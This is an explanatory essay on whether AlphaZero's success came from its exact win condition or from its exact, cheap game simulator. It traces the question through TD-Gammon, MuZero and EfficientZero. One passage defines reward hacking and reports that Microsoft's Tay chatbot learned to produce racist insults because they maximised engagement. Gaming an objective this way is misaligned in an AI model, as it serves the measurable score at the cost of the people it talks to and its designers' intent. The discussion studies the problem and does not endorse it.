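# Exact objectives and cheap perfect simulators as separate causes of AlphaZero's success

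## What AlphaZero was given: an exact win condition and an exact simulator

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced in December 2017. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) but no human games to imitate. It learned by playing against itself and went on to beat a champion program in each game. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) reports the final match results. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

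AlphaZero's designers had two advantages that people building AI for the world outside games mostly lack. The first was an exact objective. An objective is the rule that scores outcomes during training, which for AlphaZero was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. An exact objective ranks outcomes just as the designers would, so the AI can't score well by producing outcomes they don't want. Most real tasks offer only a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in that can reward such outcomes. The second advantage was an exact simulator. A simulator is a program that computes the results of an action, so that an AI can practise or look ahead without acting in the world. An exact simulator's results always match those of the task itself. AlphaZero's simulator also took very little compute to run.

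How much the exact objective and the simulator each contributed affects where we should expect AlphaZero's method to work next. If the objective contributed most, the method should work on any task with a goal people can state precisely, even a physical task. If the simulator mattered more, we should expect success wherever practice is realistic and takes few resources, and a vague goal would be the lesser obstacle.

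### Learning from wins and losses

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards behaviour that scored well. In a board game, it receives the score only at the end, so a program that loses after 80 moves has no direct evidence of which move lost the game. AlphaZero addresses this by combining a neural network with a search procedure, and by self-play, in which it plays against copies of itself and learns from the results. Self-play also keeps the opponent at the right strength, since the opponent improves whenever the program does.

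The network takes a position $s$ and returns a policy $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives the notation $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The policy gives a probability for each move. The value is a single number that predicts the final result, close to 1 for a winning position and close to −1 for a lost one. The network's adjustable weights, $\theta$, start out random, so the moves in the first games make little sense.

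Tree search means looking ahead through possible sequences of moves before choosing one. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview, the robotics researcher Eric Jang, who had just rebuilt AlphaGo (AlphaZero's ancestor), gives the size of the problem: a Go board offers up to 361 moves at a turn, and a game can last 300 turns. No computer can examine every line. AlphaZero makes 800 passes through the tree for each move it plays in training. A pass starts from the current position and walks downwards, at each step taking the move $a$ that maximises

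$$Q(s,a) + k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value found so far below that move, $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the network's policy gave it, $N(s,a)$ is the number of earlier visits, and $k$ sets the weight of the exploration bonus. Suppose a position has two legal moves and $k$ is 1. The search has visited move A 50 times, with an average value of 0.10 and a policy probability of 0.7. It has visited move B 5 times, with an average of 0.05 and a probability of 0.3. Move A scores about 0.20 and move B about 0.42, so the next pass tries B, even though A has the higher average value. As B gets more visits, its bonus shrinks and the choice depends more on the average values. When a pass reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search uses that value to update the average of every move along the path.

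### One training cycle

A cycle begins with a game. AlphaZero plays both sides, searches at every turn, and picks moves in proportion to how often the search visited them. These visit shares form a second set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. At the end the program scores the final position by the rules and obtains the outcome $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1. Every position in the game then becomes a training example, made up of the position, the search probabilities and the outcome for the player whose turn it was. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss

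$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ penalises wrong predictions of the result. For a position the network valued at 0.2, the penalty is 0.64 if the player went on to win and 1.44 if the player lost. The middle term is smallest when the network's own move probabilities match those of the search. The last term, scaled by $c$, keeps the weights small to guard against memorising particular games. The updated network then plays the next games.

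The training loop improves play because the search plays better than the network that guides it. The network learns to imitate the search, and the improved network makes the next search better still. *Simulation-based search*, by Silver and Barreto, describes algorithms of this family as interleaving policy evaluation (estimating how well the current policy does) with policy improvement (using those estimates to form a better one). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports how much search added in AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only predecessor that used nearly the same method. The finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the same network choosing moves without any search had a rating of 3,055. On this scale, a gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about three games in four. So even after 40 days of training on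 the results of earlier searches, a good part of the program's strength came from searching during play.

The win condition enters the loss only through $z$. But $z$ trains the values that guide the search, and the search produces $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, so everything the program learned about evaluating positions and choosing moves ultimately derives from the scoring rule. A mistake in that rule would have affected all of it.

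AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero's chess run took 44 million games in nine hours, or roughly 1,360 a second. Even if each game lasted only 50 moves, counting both sides, 800 passes through the search tree per move would total about 1.8 trillion. DeepMind used 5,000 of its specialised chips to play the games and, in the published version, 16 newer ones to train the network.

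### The simulator's three jobs

"The simulator" is a loose name for three separable functions that the game's rules, written as code, served in this process.

One use of the simulator was to generate practice games. Over 44 million games, the code moved the pieces, rejected illegal moves and detected when each game was over.

AlphaZero also used the simulator to compute positions during search, most of which never arise in the game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) list what AlphaZero's search took from the rules: the position that follows each move, the legal moves at each point in the tree, and whether a line has reached the end of the game. They see this dependence as the obstacle to using such planning in robotics or industrial control, where nobody has the rules. Their system, MuZero, searches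 with a learned model, a neural network trained to predict the consequences of actions, but still practises in real games.

The code also applied the scoring rule at the end of every practice game and whenever the search reached a finished position. In the search, the true result replaced the network's estimate.

The rules of chess define both how a knight moves and what counts as checkmate, so whoever programs the game gets the simulator and the objective together. We therefore can't tell from AlphaZero alone which of them mattered, because there was never a version of chess with one and without the other. Outside games, they come from different sources. A physics program can compute where a robot will set down a cup, but not whether the owner wanted it there. It is also possible to have the objective without the simulator, as when a referee can score a finished chess game from its final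 position but can't generate a new game.

Chess consists of its rules, so a checkmate in computer memory is as real as one on a wooden board, whereas a simulated bridge is only a model of a bridge. When a program moves from practice to a match, the rules and the win condition therefore stay the same. The opponent is the only part of the match that the simulator did not reproduce exactly.

"Exact" needs slight qualification. In training, AlphaZero's designers cut off chess and shogi games that ran past a maximum length and called them draws. They scored Go training games by the Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer count the result without judgement. Jang explains that two human players who see a few white stones stranded inside black territory will agree that those stones are dead, whereas Tromp-Taylor scoring credits White with them until Black captures them. AlphaGo Zero trained under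 Tromp-Taylor rules but played its matches under Chinese rules, and its 100–0 result suggests that the difference did no harm.

AlphaZero's objective scored a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1, which makes a certain draw worth the same as an even chance of winning or losing. This fits ordinary match scoring, in which a draw counts as half a win. A player who needed to win the last round to take a tournament would value a draw less.

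### Two diagnoses from 2018

Researchers named the two advantages separately in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), published within three months of the first AlphaZero paper. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, stressed that games come with a score to maximise, whereas a self-driving car needs a carefully worded objective that covers promptness, the law and the value of human life. He considered writing such objectives one of the skills that separate great machine-learning researchers from average ones. Scoring well on an objective in a way the designers did not want is known as reward hacking. One example is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016 with the objective of engaging people. According to Domingos, Tay learned to produce racist insults because they engaged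 people best, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day.

Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms at Berkeley, said all the famous results came from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". Training in simulation can give a robot arm a start, but simulations leave out details of how surfaces touch, so even screwing on a bottle cap takes practice in the real world. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, said that a true model of the environment differs hugely from one estimated from data, especially when the reality is complex.

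These answer slightly different questions, and nobody in the article weighs one against the other. An essay from the following month, *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018), just lists "cheap and easy to simulate" and "easy to score" among other properties that make Go easy to learn.

Later writers also discuss both factors but emphasize them differently. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), says a practice environment should be resettable, efficient and rewardable. The first two describe a good simulator, and the last describes an objective that a program can check. David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, emphasizes the simulator, at least in his labels. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* reports that he and the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton assign AlphaGo to an "Era of Simulation". Wei, in *Asymmetry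 of verification and verifier’s law*, nearly merges the two factors by treating the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to build a training environment. That is nearly true of a mathematics problem with an answer key, where an attempt is only text and is easy to produce. It is not true of Finn's bottle cap, because anyone can see whether the cap is on, but that does not provide a way to run a million more attempts.

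### Necessary, sufficient or multiplying

The question of how much each cause contributed can mean several things. One is whether a cause is necessary, meaning that success never comes without it. A single counterexample refutes such a claim. For example, a third possible cause of AlphaZero's success is that both players in chess and Go can see everything. Full visibility makes games easier, but superhuman play does not require it. In January 2017, Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at a form of poker in which each player's cards are hidden.

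The exact objective and the exact simulator were not sufficient for AlphaZero's success, even together, because chess programmers had both for decades before it. NeuroChess, a self-trained program of the 1990s, won 13% of its games against the ordinary chess program GnuChess. Two early programs that learned Go by self-play, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level. AlphaZero added deep networks, search inside the training loop and far more computing power. Those ingredients have since become cheap, and Jang puts the cost of a rebuild at a few thousand dollars of rented computing. The two advantages therefore do not explain why AlphaZero succeeded where NeuroChess had not, but they may explain why the method mastered chess and Go before tasks in kitchens and hospitals.

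The remaining possibility is that the two causes multiply. Let $o$ be how closely the objective tracks what the designers want and $m$ the amount of faithful practice, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let success be $S = o \times m$. Raising $o$ from 0.5 to 1 then adds 0.5 to success when practice is plentiful ($m = 1$) but only 0.05 when it is scarce ($m = 0.1$). In that case, no share of AlphaZero's success could be credited to the objective alone, just as no share of a field's area comes from its width alone. One could still ask which factor is lower in a given case, and so which is worth raising.

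Even the product formula may make a bad objective look better than it is, because it implies that more practice never hurts. A system that practises on a proxy can become more skilled at exactly the behaviour its designers did not want, so that more practice makes the result worse. On this view, the simulator determines how much skill a system gains and the objective what that skill is for.

Cases that had both advantages, or only one, can tell these possibilities apart.

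| | Simulator exact and cheap | Simulator inexact, limited or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Objective exact | AlphaZero's chess, shogi and Go; backgammon; Diplomacy; proofs with a proof checker | MuZero; EfficientZero; chess learned from recorded games; a robot arm screwing on a bottle cap |
| Objective a proxy | Building tasks in Minecraft; simulated tasks with a reward learned from human judgements; code scored by tests | Self-driving cars in traffic; Tay; AI research experiments |

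Several placements are matters of degree. In the upper right, MuZero lacks the simulator only inside its search. EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, is also limited to little play, so it tests sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. Chess from recorded games is the most extreme case because the system learns offline, from a fixed record of past behaviour with no new practice. A proof checker is a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct, and for a precisely stated theorem its result is as final as checkmate. Tests for code are also verifiers, but they try only some of the inputs a program will receive, so a program can pass them and still be wrong.

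According to Quanta, the objective for self-driving cars is hard to specify, and simulators miss bad weather, cyclists and the occasional bird flying at the camera. If the task is only to drive round a circuit in the shortest time, the objective becomes nearly exact, but the simulator is no better than before.

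## Backgammon: the first dispute over why self-play worked

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM wrote TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by self-play and came close to the level of the best human players. Like AlphaZero, it had an exact objective and a perfect simulator that took little compute to run. Tesauro already counted both among the attractions of board games in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995). Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University then asked whether his learning algorithm explained the program's success. They replaced it with a much cruder one, and the program still learned to play.

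### How TD-Gammon learned

In backgammon, two players roll dice to move 15 checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. The first to take all their checkers off the board wins. Landing on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start, and players can also build walls that the opponent can't pass. The dice make deep search impractical because the 21 possible rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each, multiply the number of continuations by several hundred per turn, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. Tesauro's first programs therefore used a network to score the position after each legal move and played the move with the best score, without searching further ahead.

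"TD" stands for temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction using the prediction that follows it. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, gives the rule for changing the network's weights $w$ after each move:

$$\Delta w_t = \alpha\,(P_{t+1}-P_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w P_k$$

Here $P_t$ is the network's estimate, at move $t$, of White's chance of winning. If the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after a move, the rule treats the difference of 0.10 as an error in the earlier estimates and shifts the weights to raise them. The gradient $\nabla_w P_k$ gives the direction of the shift and $\alpha$ scales its size. Tesauro set $\lambda$ to 0.7, so the latest position gets the full correction, the one before it gets 0.7 of it, and the one before that gets 0.49 of it. At the end of the game, the result, 1 if White won and 0 if Black did,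 replaces $P_{t+1}$.

For the full game, Tesauro gave the network separate outputs for ordinary wins and for gammons, which count double because the loser has not taken off any checkers. The objective was exact except that the training left out triple wins, which are very rare, and the doubling cube, which players use to raise the stakes.

The best network that saw only the raw board, with no hints about good play, had 40 hidden units (the units between input and output) and trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation. Such networks won about 1% of their games against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program, before training, and this one won 66% afterward. Tesauro estimated that a decent intermediate player would win about 60% against Gammontool and an expert 75%. Boyan (1992) implemented the method independently and confirmed the results.

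TD-Gammon reached champion level only after Tesauro supplemented the raw board with hand-made inputs for features experts look at, such as the strength of a blockade. With these, version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players in 1991. Version 2.1, which also looked two moves ahead, finished one point behind the former world champion Bill Robertie after 40 games. Tournament players changed how they opened the game after studying the program's analysis. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets*, a 2002 paper, reports that with shallow lookahead TD-Gammon surpassed the best humans.

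Tesauro also roughly estimated how many games training should take. A game's outcome carries one bit of information, or two if gammons count. The network had several thousand weights, each probably needing four to eight bits of precision, so it should need tens of thousands of games. By this estimate, even an exact win condition supplies very little information per game, and a program can learn from it only if games are plentiful.

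### Replacing the learning algorithm

Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, kept the game, the self-play and almost the same network, with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights. They replaced temporal-difference learning with hill-climbing, which makes random changes to the weights and keeps those that help.

They started with a champion whose weights were all zero. At each step the program added a little random noise to the weights to create a challenger, and the two played a short match. In the first version, a challenger that won more than half the games simply became the new champion. The players improved quickly and then sank into mediocrity, because a lucky challenger could displace a better champion. Pollack and Blair called this the Buster Douglas effect, after a boxer who held the world heavyweight title for nine months. To reduce the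 luck, they had the players repeat each game with the order of play reversed and the same dice. They also moved the champion only a twentieth of the way towards a winning challenger:

$$\text{champion} \leftarrow 0.95 \times \text{champion} + 0.05 \times \text{challenger}$$

At first a challenger had to win three games out of four, and late in training seven out of eight.

This algorithm uses the win condition only to decide which of two players is better. It does not predict the result or work out which moves mattered. Pollack and Blair measured its progress against Pubeval, a program that Tesauro had trained on human experts' choices and released to the public. The champion won no games against Pubeval at the start, about a third after 20,000 generations and 40% after 100,000. Their best player won about 45%.

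They also tested how much self-play contributed by training new players against a fixed opponent taken from the original run. Players facing a weak opponent learned quickly at first, but their progress tapered off once they were winning most games. Those facing a strong opponent learned very slowly at first because they hardly ever won. Players that trained against the current champion outperformed all of these, apparently because their chance of winning stayed near 50%.

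In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair called Tesauro's learning method "non-essential" for TD-Gammon's success. In the later journal version, they granted that it gave "some advantage" but still denied that it was the primary cause. They credited the dynamics of backgammon together with co-evolution, their term for training in which the opponent improves along with the learner.

### Dice, draws and comebacks

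A program that trains by playing itself can settle into one kind of game and stay bad at the others. Tesauro had already suggested that dice help to prevent this by forcing the players into a wide range of positions. Dice also help games to finish. Checkers move backwards only when an opponent hits them, so even two random players reach a result within several thousand moves. In some games without dice, random players could repeat a cycle of moves forever, leaving the program no result to learn from. Tesauro added that dice make the function the network has to learn smoother, since a small change in a backgammon position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly. In chess, perfect play from any position leads to a win, a loss or a draw, and moving one pawn may change the result.

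Pollack and Blair thought self-play worked in backgammon partly because one roll can reverse the game. Randomness alone was not enough, since Monopoly also has dice but an early lead there tends to grow. To measure how often backgammon games could be reversed, they took positions from their final network's games against itself and played each one out 200 times with different dice. As long as the two sides could still hit each other, a player's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%. Almost every move could therefore affect the result, and the program could learn from it. In many other tasks, an early blunder decides the result, and the program learns nothing from what it does afterwards.

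Backgammon also has no draws. Pollack and Blair compared self-play to a lesson in which one program is both teacher and student. The student avoids correction if the teacher finds no weaknesses, and in chess it could do this by steering every game towards a draw. They called such outcomes mediocre stable states. The win condition is still exact, but a program that always draws against itself gets no sign that a different opponent would beat it.

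AlphaZero later mastered three games that have no dice, so self-play does not need them. AlphaZero gets some of the variety that dice provide by choosing its training moves partly at random. But dice may have mattered a good deal for the weaker methods of the 1990s, which would fit NeuroChess's poor results.

### Tesauro's reply

Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, found it surprising and worth further study that Pollack and Blair's hill-climbing worked at all, but disputed how well it had worked. Pollack and Blair did not have Gammontool or Tesauro's 1992 networks, so they had compared strengths indirectly. Networks trained by a method like Pubeval's had done about as well against Gammontool as the 1992 networks, and Pubeval had learned from more data. They inferred that Pubeval was the stronger program, and that a player winning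 45% of its games against Pubeval must be close in strength to Tesauro's networks. Tesauro checked by playing the 1992 networks against Pubeval for 10,000 games each.

| Player | Hidden units | Wins against Pubeval |
|---|---|---|
| Tesauro's 1992 network | 40 | 60.2% |
| Tesauro's 1992 network | 20 | 55.7% |
| Tesauro's 1992 network | 10 | 50.7% |
| Pollack and Blair's hill-climber | 20 | 40–45% |
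| Tesauro's rerun of hill-climbing | 20 | 41% at best |

The fair comparison is between networks with 20 hidden units. Tesauro equated one percentage point against Pubeval with about 35 points on the rating scale used in human tournaments. By that measure, his network led the hill-climber by roughly 400 to 550 points, about the distance between an average player and a world-class one. The test slightly favoured the hill-climber, because it had trained only to win, while Tesauro's network also played for gammons, which earned nothing extra in the test. Pollack and Blair had suspected that the 1992 scores were too high because Gammontool had played the closing race for both sides. When Tesauro let Pubeval do the same, the 20-unit network's score rose only from 55.7% to 57.1%.

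Tesauro's working hypothesis was that hill-climbing had found only a linear strategy, which gives each feature of the board a fixed value regardless of the rest of the position. Such a strategy can't reflect that holding the 7 point, just outside a player's home area, is useful early in the game but a liability once the other checkers are home. Pubeval consists of two linear functions, so a network that can represent more than that ought to beat it, but the hill-climber did not. In Tesauro's rerun, the weights also stayed so small that the network behaved almost exactly like a linear one. Tesauro's own networks had learned linear strategies first too, and these already beat typical human beginners. If the hypothesis is right, hill-climbing stopped at a stage that temporal-difference learning passes through.

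There is also a general reason to expect the algorithm to matter. In *Investigating Learning Rates for Evolution and Temporal Difference Learning*, Lucas calculated upper limits on how much each method could learn from a game. A hill-climber learns only which of two players won a match, which is at most one bit. A match takes at least two games if each player is to move first once, so the limit is half a bit per game. Temporal-difference learning also uses the sequence of positions within the game. For Othello, with about 60 moves and seven options at each, Lucas puts its limit at about 166 bits. This limit is very loose, since early in training the network is only matching one meaningless estimate to another. But in a small game Lucas designed as a test, temporal-difference learning found the best strategy in far fewer games.

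Other evolutionary methods have done better than Pollack and Blair's. In *GP-Gammon*, Azaria and Sipper evolved strategies by genetic programming, which breeds and mutates whole programs. Their best strategy won 58% of 1,000 games against Pubeval.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

Pollack and Blair recommended that when a method works well on a task, researchers should also try the weakest possible algorithm on it, to see how much of the success is due to the method. That seems right. Their experiment showed that with an exact win condition, a simulator that needs little compute, and self-play, a very crude learner can go from no wins against Pubeval to 40%. But whether an ingredient is essential depends on the level of play. Temporal-difference learning was not essential for winning 40%, but the experiment gave no evidence that a 20-unit network could win 56% without it. Pollack and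 Blair could not have known how large that difference was without a direct benchmark.

A failed substitution is harder to interpret than a successful one. When Pollack and Blair repeated their first run ten times with the same settings, only one of the ten players was competitive, because the program had raised the number of wins it required of challengers too early. They then tied that requirement to how often challengers were succeeding, and all ten new runs produced competitive players. If they had stopped after the nine failures, they might have wrongly concluded that hill-climbing could not learn backgammon.

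Neither side varied the objective or the simulator, so we can't learn from the dispute which contributed more. Tesauro expected the simulator to be harder to replace outside games. In financial trading, for example, a program might have only a fixed amount of historical data. Tesauro advised starting with tasks such as robot navigation, where a computer can simulate most of what matters.

One of Tesauro's 1992 experiments comes closer to separating the two causes. He trained networks of the same design as his self-taught ones to copy a human expert's choices in more than 15,000 positions. These imitators agreed with the expert on test positions more often than the self-taught networks did, but the best self-taught network won 55% of 10,000 games against the best imitator. Agreement with the expert was a proxy objective, and the stronger player scored lower on it.

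The networks trained to imitate an expert had a second disadvantage, because they learned without ever playing out their choices and getting the results. Tesauro noticed that the expert's style often led these networks into complicated positions that they could not play well, which looks more like a lack of practice than a fault in the objective. Training a network on recorded games and their results would have kept the exact objective without the practice.

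## MuZero, EfficientZero and recorded chess: an exact objective with less and less simulator

Tesauro's imitation networks were trained without the win condition or practice games. Since 2019, researchers have built game-playing programs that still learn from an exact score but rely less and less on a simulator. MuZero searches without being given the rules. EfficientZero does too, and it learns from only about two hours of play. MuZero Unplugged trains only on recorded play.

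### How MuZero looks ahead without the rules

MuZero replaces AlphaZero's rule code only inside the search. Its learned model has three parts, all neural networks:

$$s^0=h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad r^k,s^k=g_\theta(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad \mathbf{p}^k,v^k=f_\theta(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far, such as the recent board positions, into a list of numbers called the hidden state, $s^0$. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible move $a^k$, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward $r^k$. The prediction function $f$ returns a policy and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position. To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies $h$ once and $g$ three times, without ever working out what the board would look like.

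For training, MuZero takes a position from a game it has already played, feeds the next five moves of that game through $g$, and compares its predictions at each step with what happened. In a board game, the loss is AlphaZero's, added up over the starting position and the five that follow:

$$l=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[(z-v^k)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}^k\Big]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

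As before, $z$ is the final result and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds the search's move probabilities. In games that award points during play, another term penalises errors in the predicted rewards. Suppose a training example starts just before move 30 of a game that White won. After the model has processed moves 30 to 34, it should predict a White win and the search's probabilities for move 35. If it gives White a value of 0.1, the penalty is $(1-0.1)^2=0.81$. No term compares the hidden state with the actual board, so the network can discard anything that doesn't help predict results and good moves.

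Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero a list of legal moves only for the current position, not for the later positions in its search. The network quickly learned not to predict moves that never occurred in its games. The search also doesn't detect checkmate and can continue past it, so the researchers trained the network to keep predicting the same result after a game ends.

MuZero's search did not have the rules, but its practice games still followed them, so it could learn from as many correct examples as it needed. For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 of its chips to play and 16 to train the network.

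### Learned and perfect models compared

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, even though it used less computation for each position. Schrittwieser and colleagues then tested whether the learned model held up in longer searches. Both programs had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, and the test gave them up to ten seconds a move in Go. MuZero kept up with AlphaZero and its perfect model throughout, so in Go, at least, a program that has played enough games can plan without the rules, even though errors in a learned model can compound as the search builds one prediction on another.

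Go may be an easy case, because a move in a given position always has the same effect. DeepMind also trained MuZero on 57 Atari 2600 games, where search helped much less. The score rose slightly as search increased to about 100 passes through the search tree per move, then levelled off. MuZero played well even when it followed its policy without looking ahead.

Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate in Atari than in Go. Atari games may also demand less precise calculation. Searching with the Atari emulator, the program that reproduces the console, could have distinguished between these explanations, but the researchers compared learned and perfect models only in Go.

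Planning seems to have mattered more during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training targets with those of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action without planning. The program then learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

### How much practice MuZero needed

In Atari, the objective is the game's own score, which is exact as long as the designers want only a high score. MuZero departs from it slightly by discounting later points by 0.3% per step, so a point 1,000 steps away counts about 5% as much as an immediate one.

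Researchers report Atari results on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a human tester. MuZero's median over the 57 games was 2,041% with 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. A version limited to 200 million frames per game, or about five and a half weeks, had a median of 731%.

Planning appears to help most when practice is limited. The best earlier program without a learned model, R2D2, had a median score of 1,921% with 37.5 billion frames, close to MuZero's result. With 200 million frames, the best such program reached 431%, compared with MuZero's 731%.

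Ample practice with an exact score was not always enough. MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753, and 0 in Pitfall, where the tester scored 6,464. Points in Montezuma's Revenge come only after a long series of correct actions, so a program that starts by acting almost at random may never earn any. If its score stays at 0, the program has nothing to learn from, even though the score is exact.

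The 200-million-frame version made better use of its games with Reanalyse. With this technique, the program searches stored positions again using its latest network, then trains on the improved moves and values.

Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, used Reanalyse to vary the amount of practice while keeping the objective and total computation the same. With an updated network, the median score was 1,332% for 2 billion frames per game, 1,006% for 200 million and 127% for 20 million. The first tenfold cut in practice reduced the score by about a quarter, and the second reduced the remaining score by seven-eighths.

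This is good evidence that practice matters even when the objective is exact and computation is plentiful. It also shows that extra frames add little when there are already many. So if success is the product of the objective and the practice, $S = o \times m$, then $m$ can't simply be the number of frames.

### EfficientZero: two hours of play

The Atari 100k benchmark limits a program to 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. The program repeats each action for four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours of play, per game. MuZero does badly under this limit, with a median score of 23%.

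Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, made three changes to MuZero and called the result EfficientZero. They started from the contrast with human learners, estimating that a professional plays about five games a day. At that rate, AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess would take about 24,000 years.

EfficientZero's most important change to MuZero was an additional training target for the learned model. MuZero trains its model only on rewards, values and policies, which provide little information in a game where points are rare. EfficientZero also trains the model so that the hidden state it predicts matches the one it computes from the screen that actually followed. Each frame of play therefore provides far more information, because a hidden state consists of at least several hundred numbers and a reward is only one.

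EfficientZero also changed how MuZero predicts rewards. MuZero predicts the reward at every step, and its errors add up over a long search. In Pong, for example, a player who stands still will clearly miss the ball, but it is hard to predict on exactly which frame the point will be lost. EfficientZero directly predicts the total reward over the next $k$ steps, $\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so it doesn't need to know the exact frame.

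The last change corrects for old data. With so little play, a program has to keep learning from games that a much weaker version of itself played, and the rewards in those games reflect the weaker version's mistakes. EfficientZero uses only the first $l$ rewards after a stored position and estimates the rest with a new search. If $l$ is 2, the network learns to predict this value for the position at step $t$:

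$$u_t+\gamma u_{t+1}+\gamma^2\,\nu_{t+2}$$

Here $u_t$ and $u_{t+1}$ are the recorded rewards, and $\nu_{t+2}$ is the value that a search with the current network gives the position two steps later. The older the game, the smaller $l$ is, so the program relies less on what the weaker version that played it did.

With all three changes, EfficientZero had a mean score of 194% and a median of 109%, and it beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games. DQN, a DeepMind program from the previous decade, had needed 500 times as much play for a similar result. Removing just one change at a time reduced EfficientZero's median to 34% without the comparison of hidden states, 55% without the reward change, and 84% without the correction for old data.

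The large effect of comparing hidden states suggests that a simulator contributes information beyond the score. Tesauro estimated that the result of a backgammon game carries only one or two bits of information. EfficientZero needs little play partly because it learns from how the game responds to its actions, whether or not they score points. That information comes from the simulator, and a more exact objective would not supply it.

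### What has improved since EfficientZero

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raised the mean to 243% and the median to 129%. It searches fewer possible lines than EfficientZero and relies more on search to revalue old positions. Its lead over other methods shrank with more play, as we would expect if its main advantage is making up for a lack of practice.

*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (July 2025) still named EfficientZero V2 as the state of the art. The main alternatives don't search when they play. DreamerV3 and TWISTER practise inside a learned model. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) introduced TWISTER and reported the best result so far for a program of that kind. BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster", has no model to plan or practise in, although it learns to predict future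 hidden states as a training aid. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (August 2026) improved on BBF's median with a group of networks that correct one another's overestimates.

| Program | Use of a learned model | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, at the two-hour limit | Search | 56% | 23% |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Search | 194% | 109% |
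| DreamerV3 (2023) | Practice | 112% | 49% |
| BBF (2023) | Training aid only | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | Search | 243% | 129% |
| TWISTER (2025) | Practice | 162% | 77% |
| Group of Q-learning networks (2026) | None | 180% | 105% |

EfficientZero V2 leads on both measures, but programs that never look ahead come fairly close. Planning therefore isn't necessary for learning Atari games from little play. MuZero also gained little from search in these games, but planning may matter more in chess or Go.

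Extra computation can also make up for some missing practice. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five BBF networks together and averaged their estimates. The average of the middle half of their results was 96% of the human score, compared with 84% for a single BBF network in the same set-up, but this took about eight times as much computation. Enlarging a single network to roughly the combined size of the five lowered its score to 72%, probably because it overfitted the small amount of data.

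These programs mostly train a new network for each game. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a score of 110% with one network for all the games, close to the 114% that STORM, an earlier program, scored in the paper's tests.

"Human level" is a modest standard here, since the human testers had also had only about two hours to get used to each game. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), no program, even with unlimited practice, had averaged 80% of the human world records. EfficientZero's results were also uneven. It scored three times as much as the human in Asterix, but 97 points to the human's 69,571 in Private Eye.

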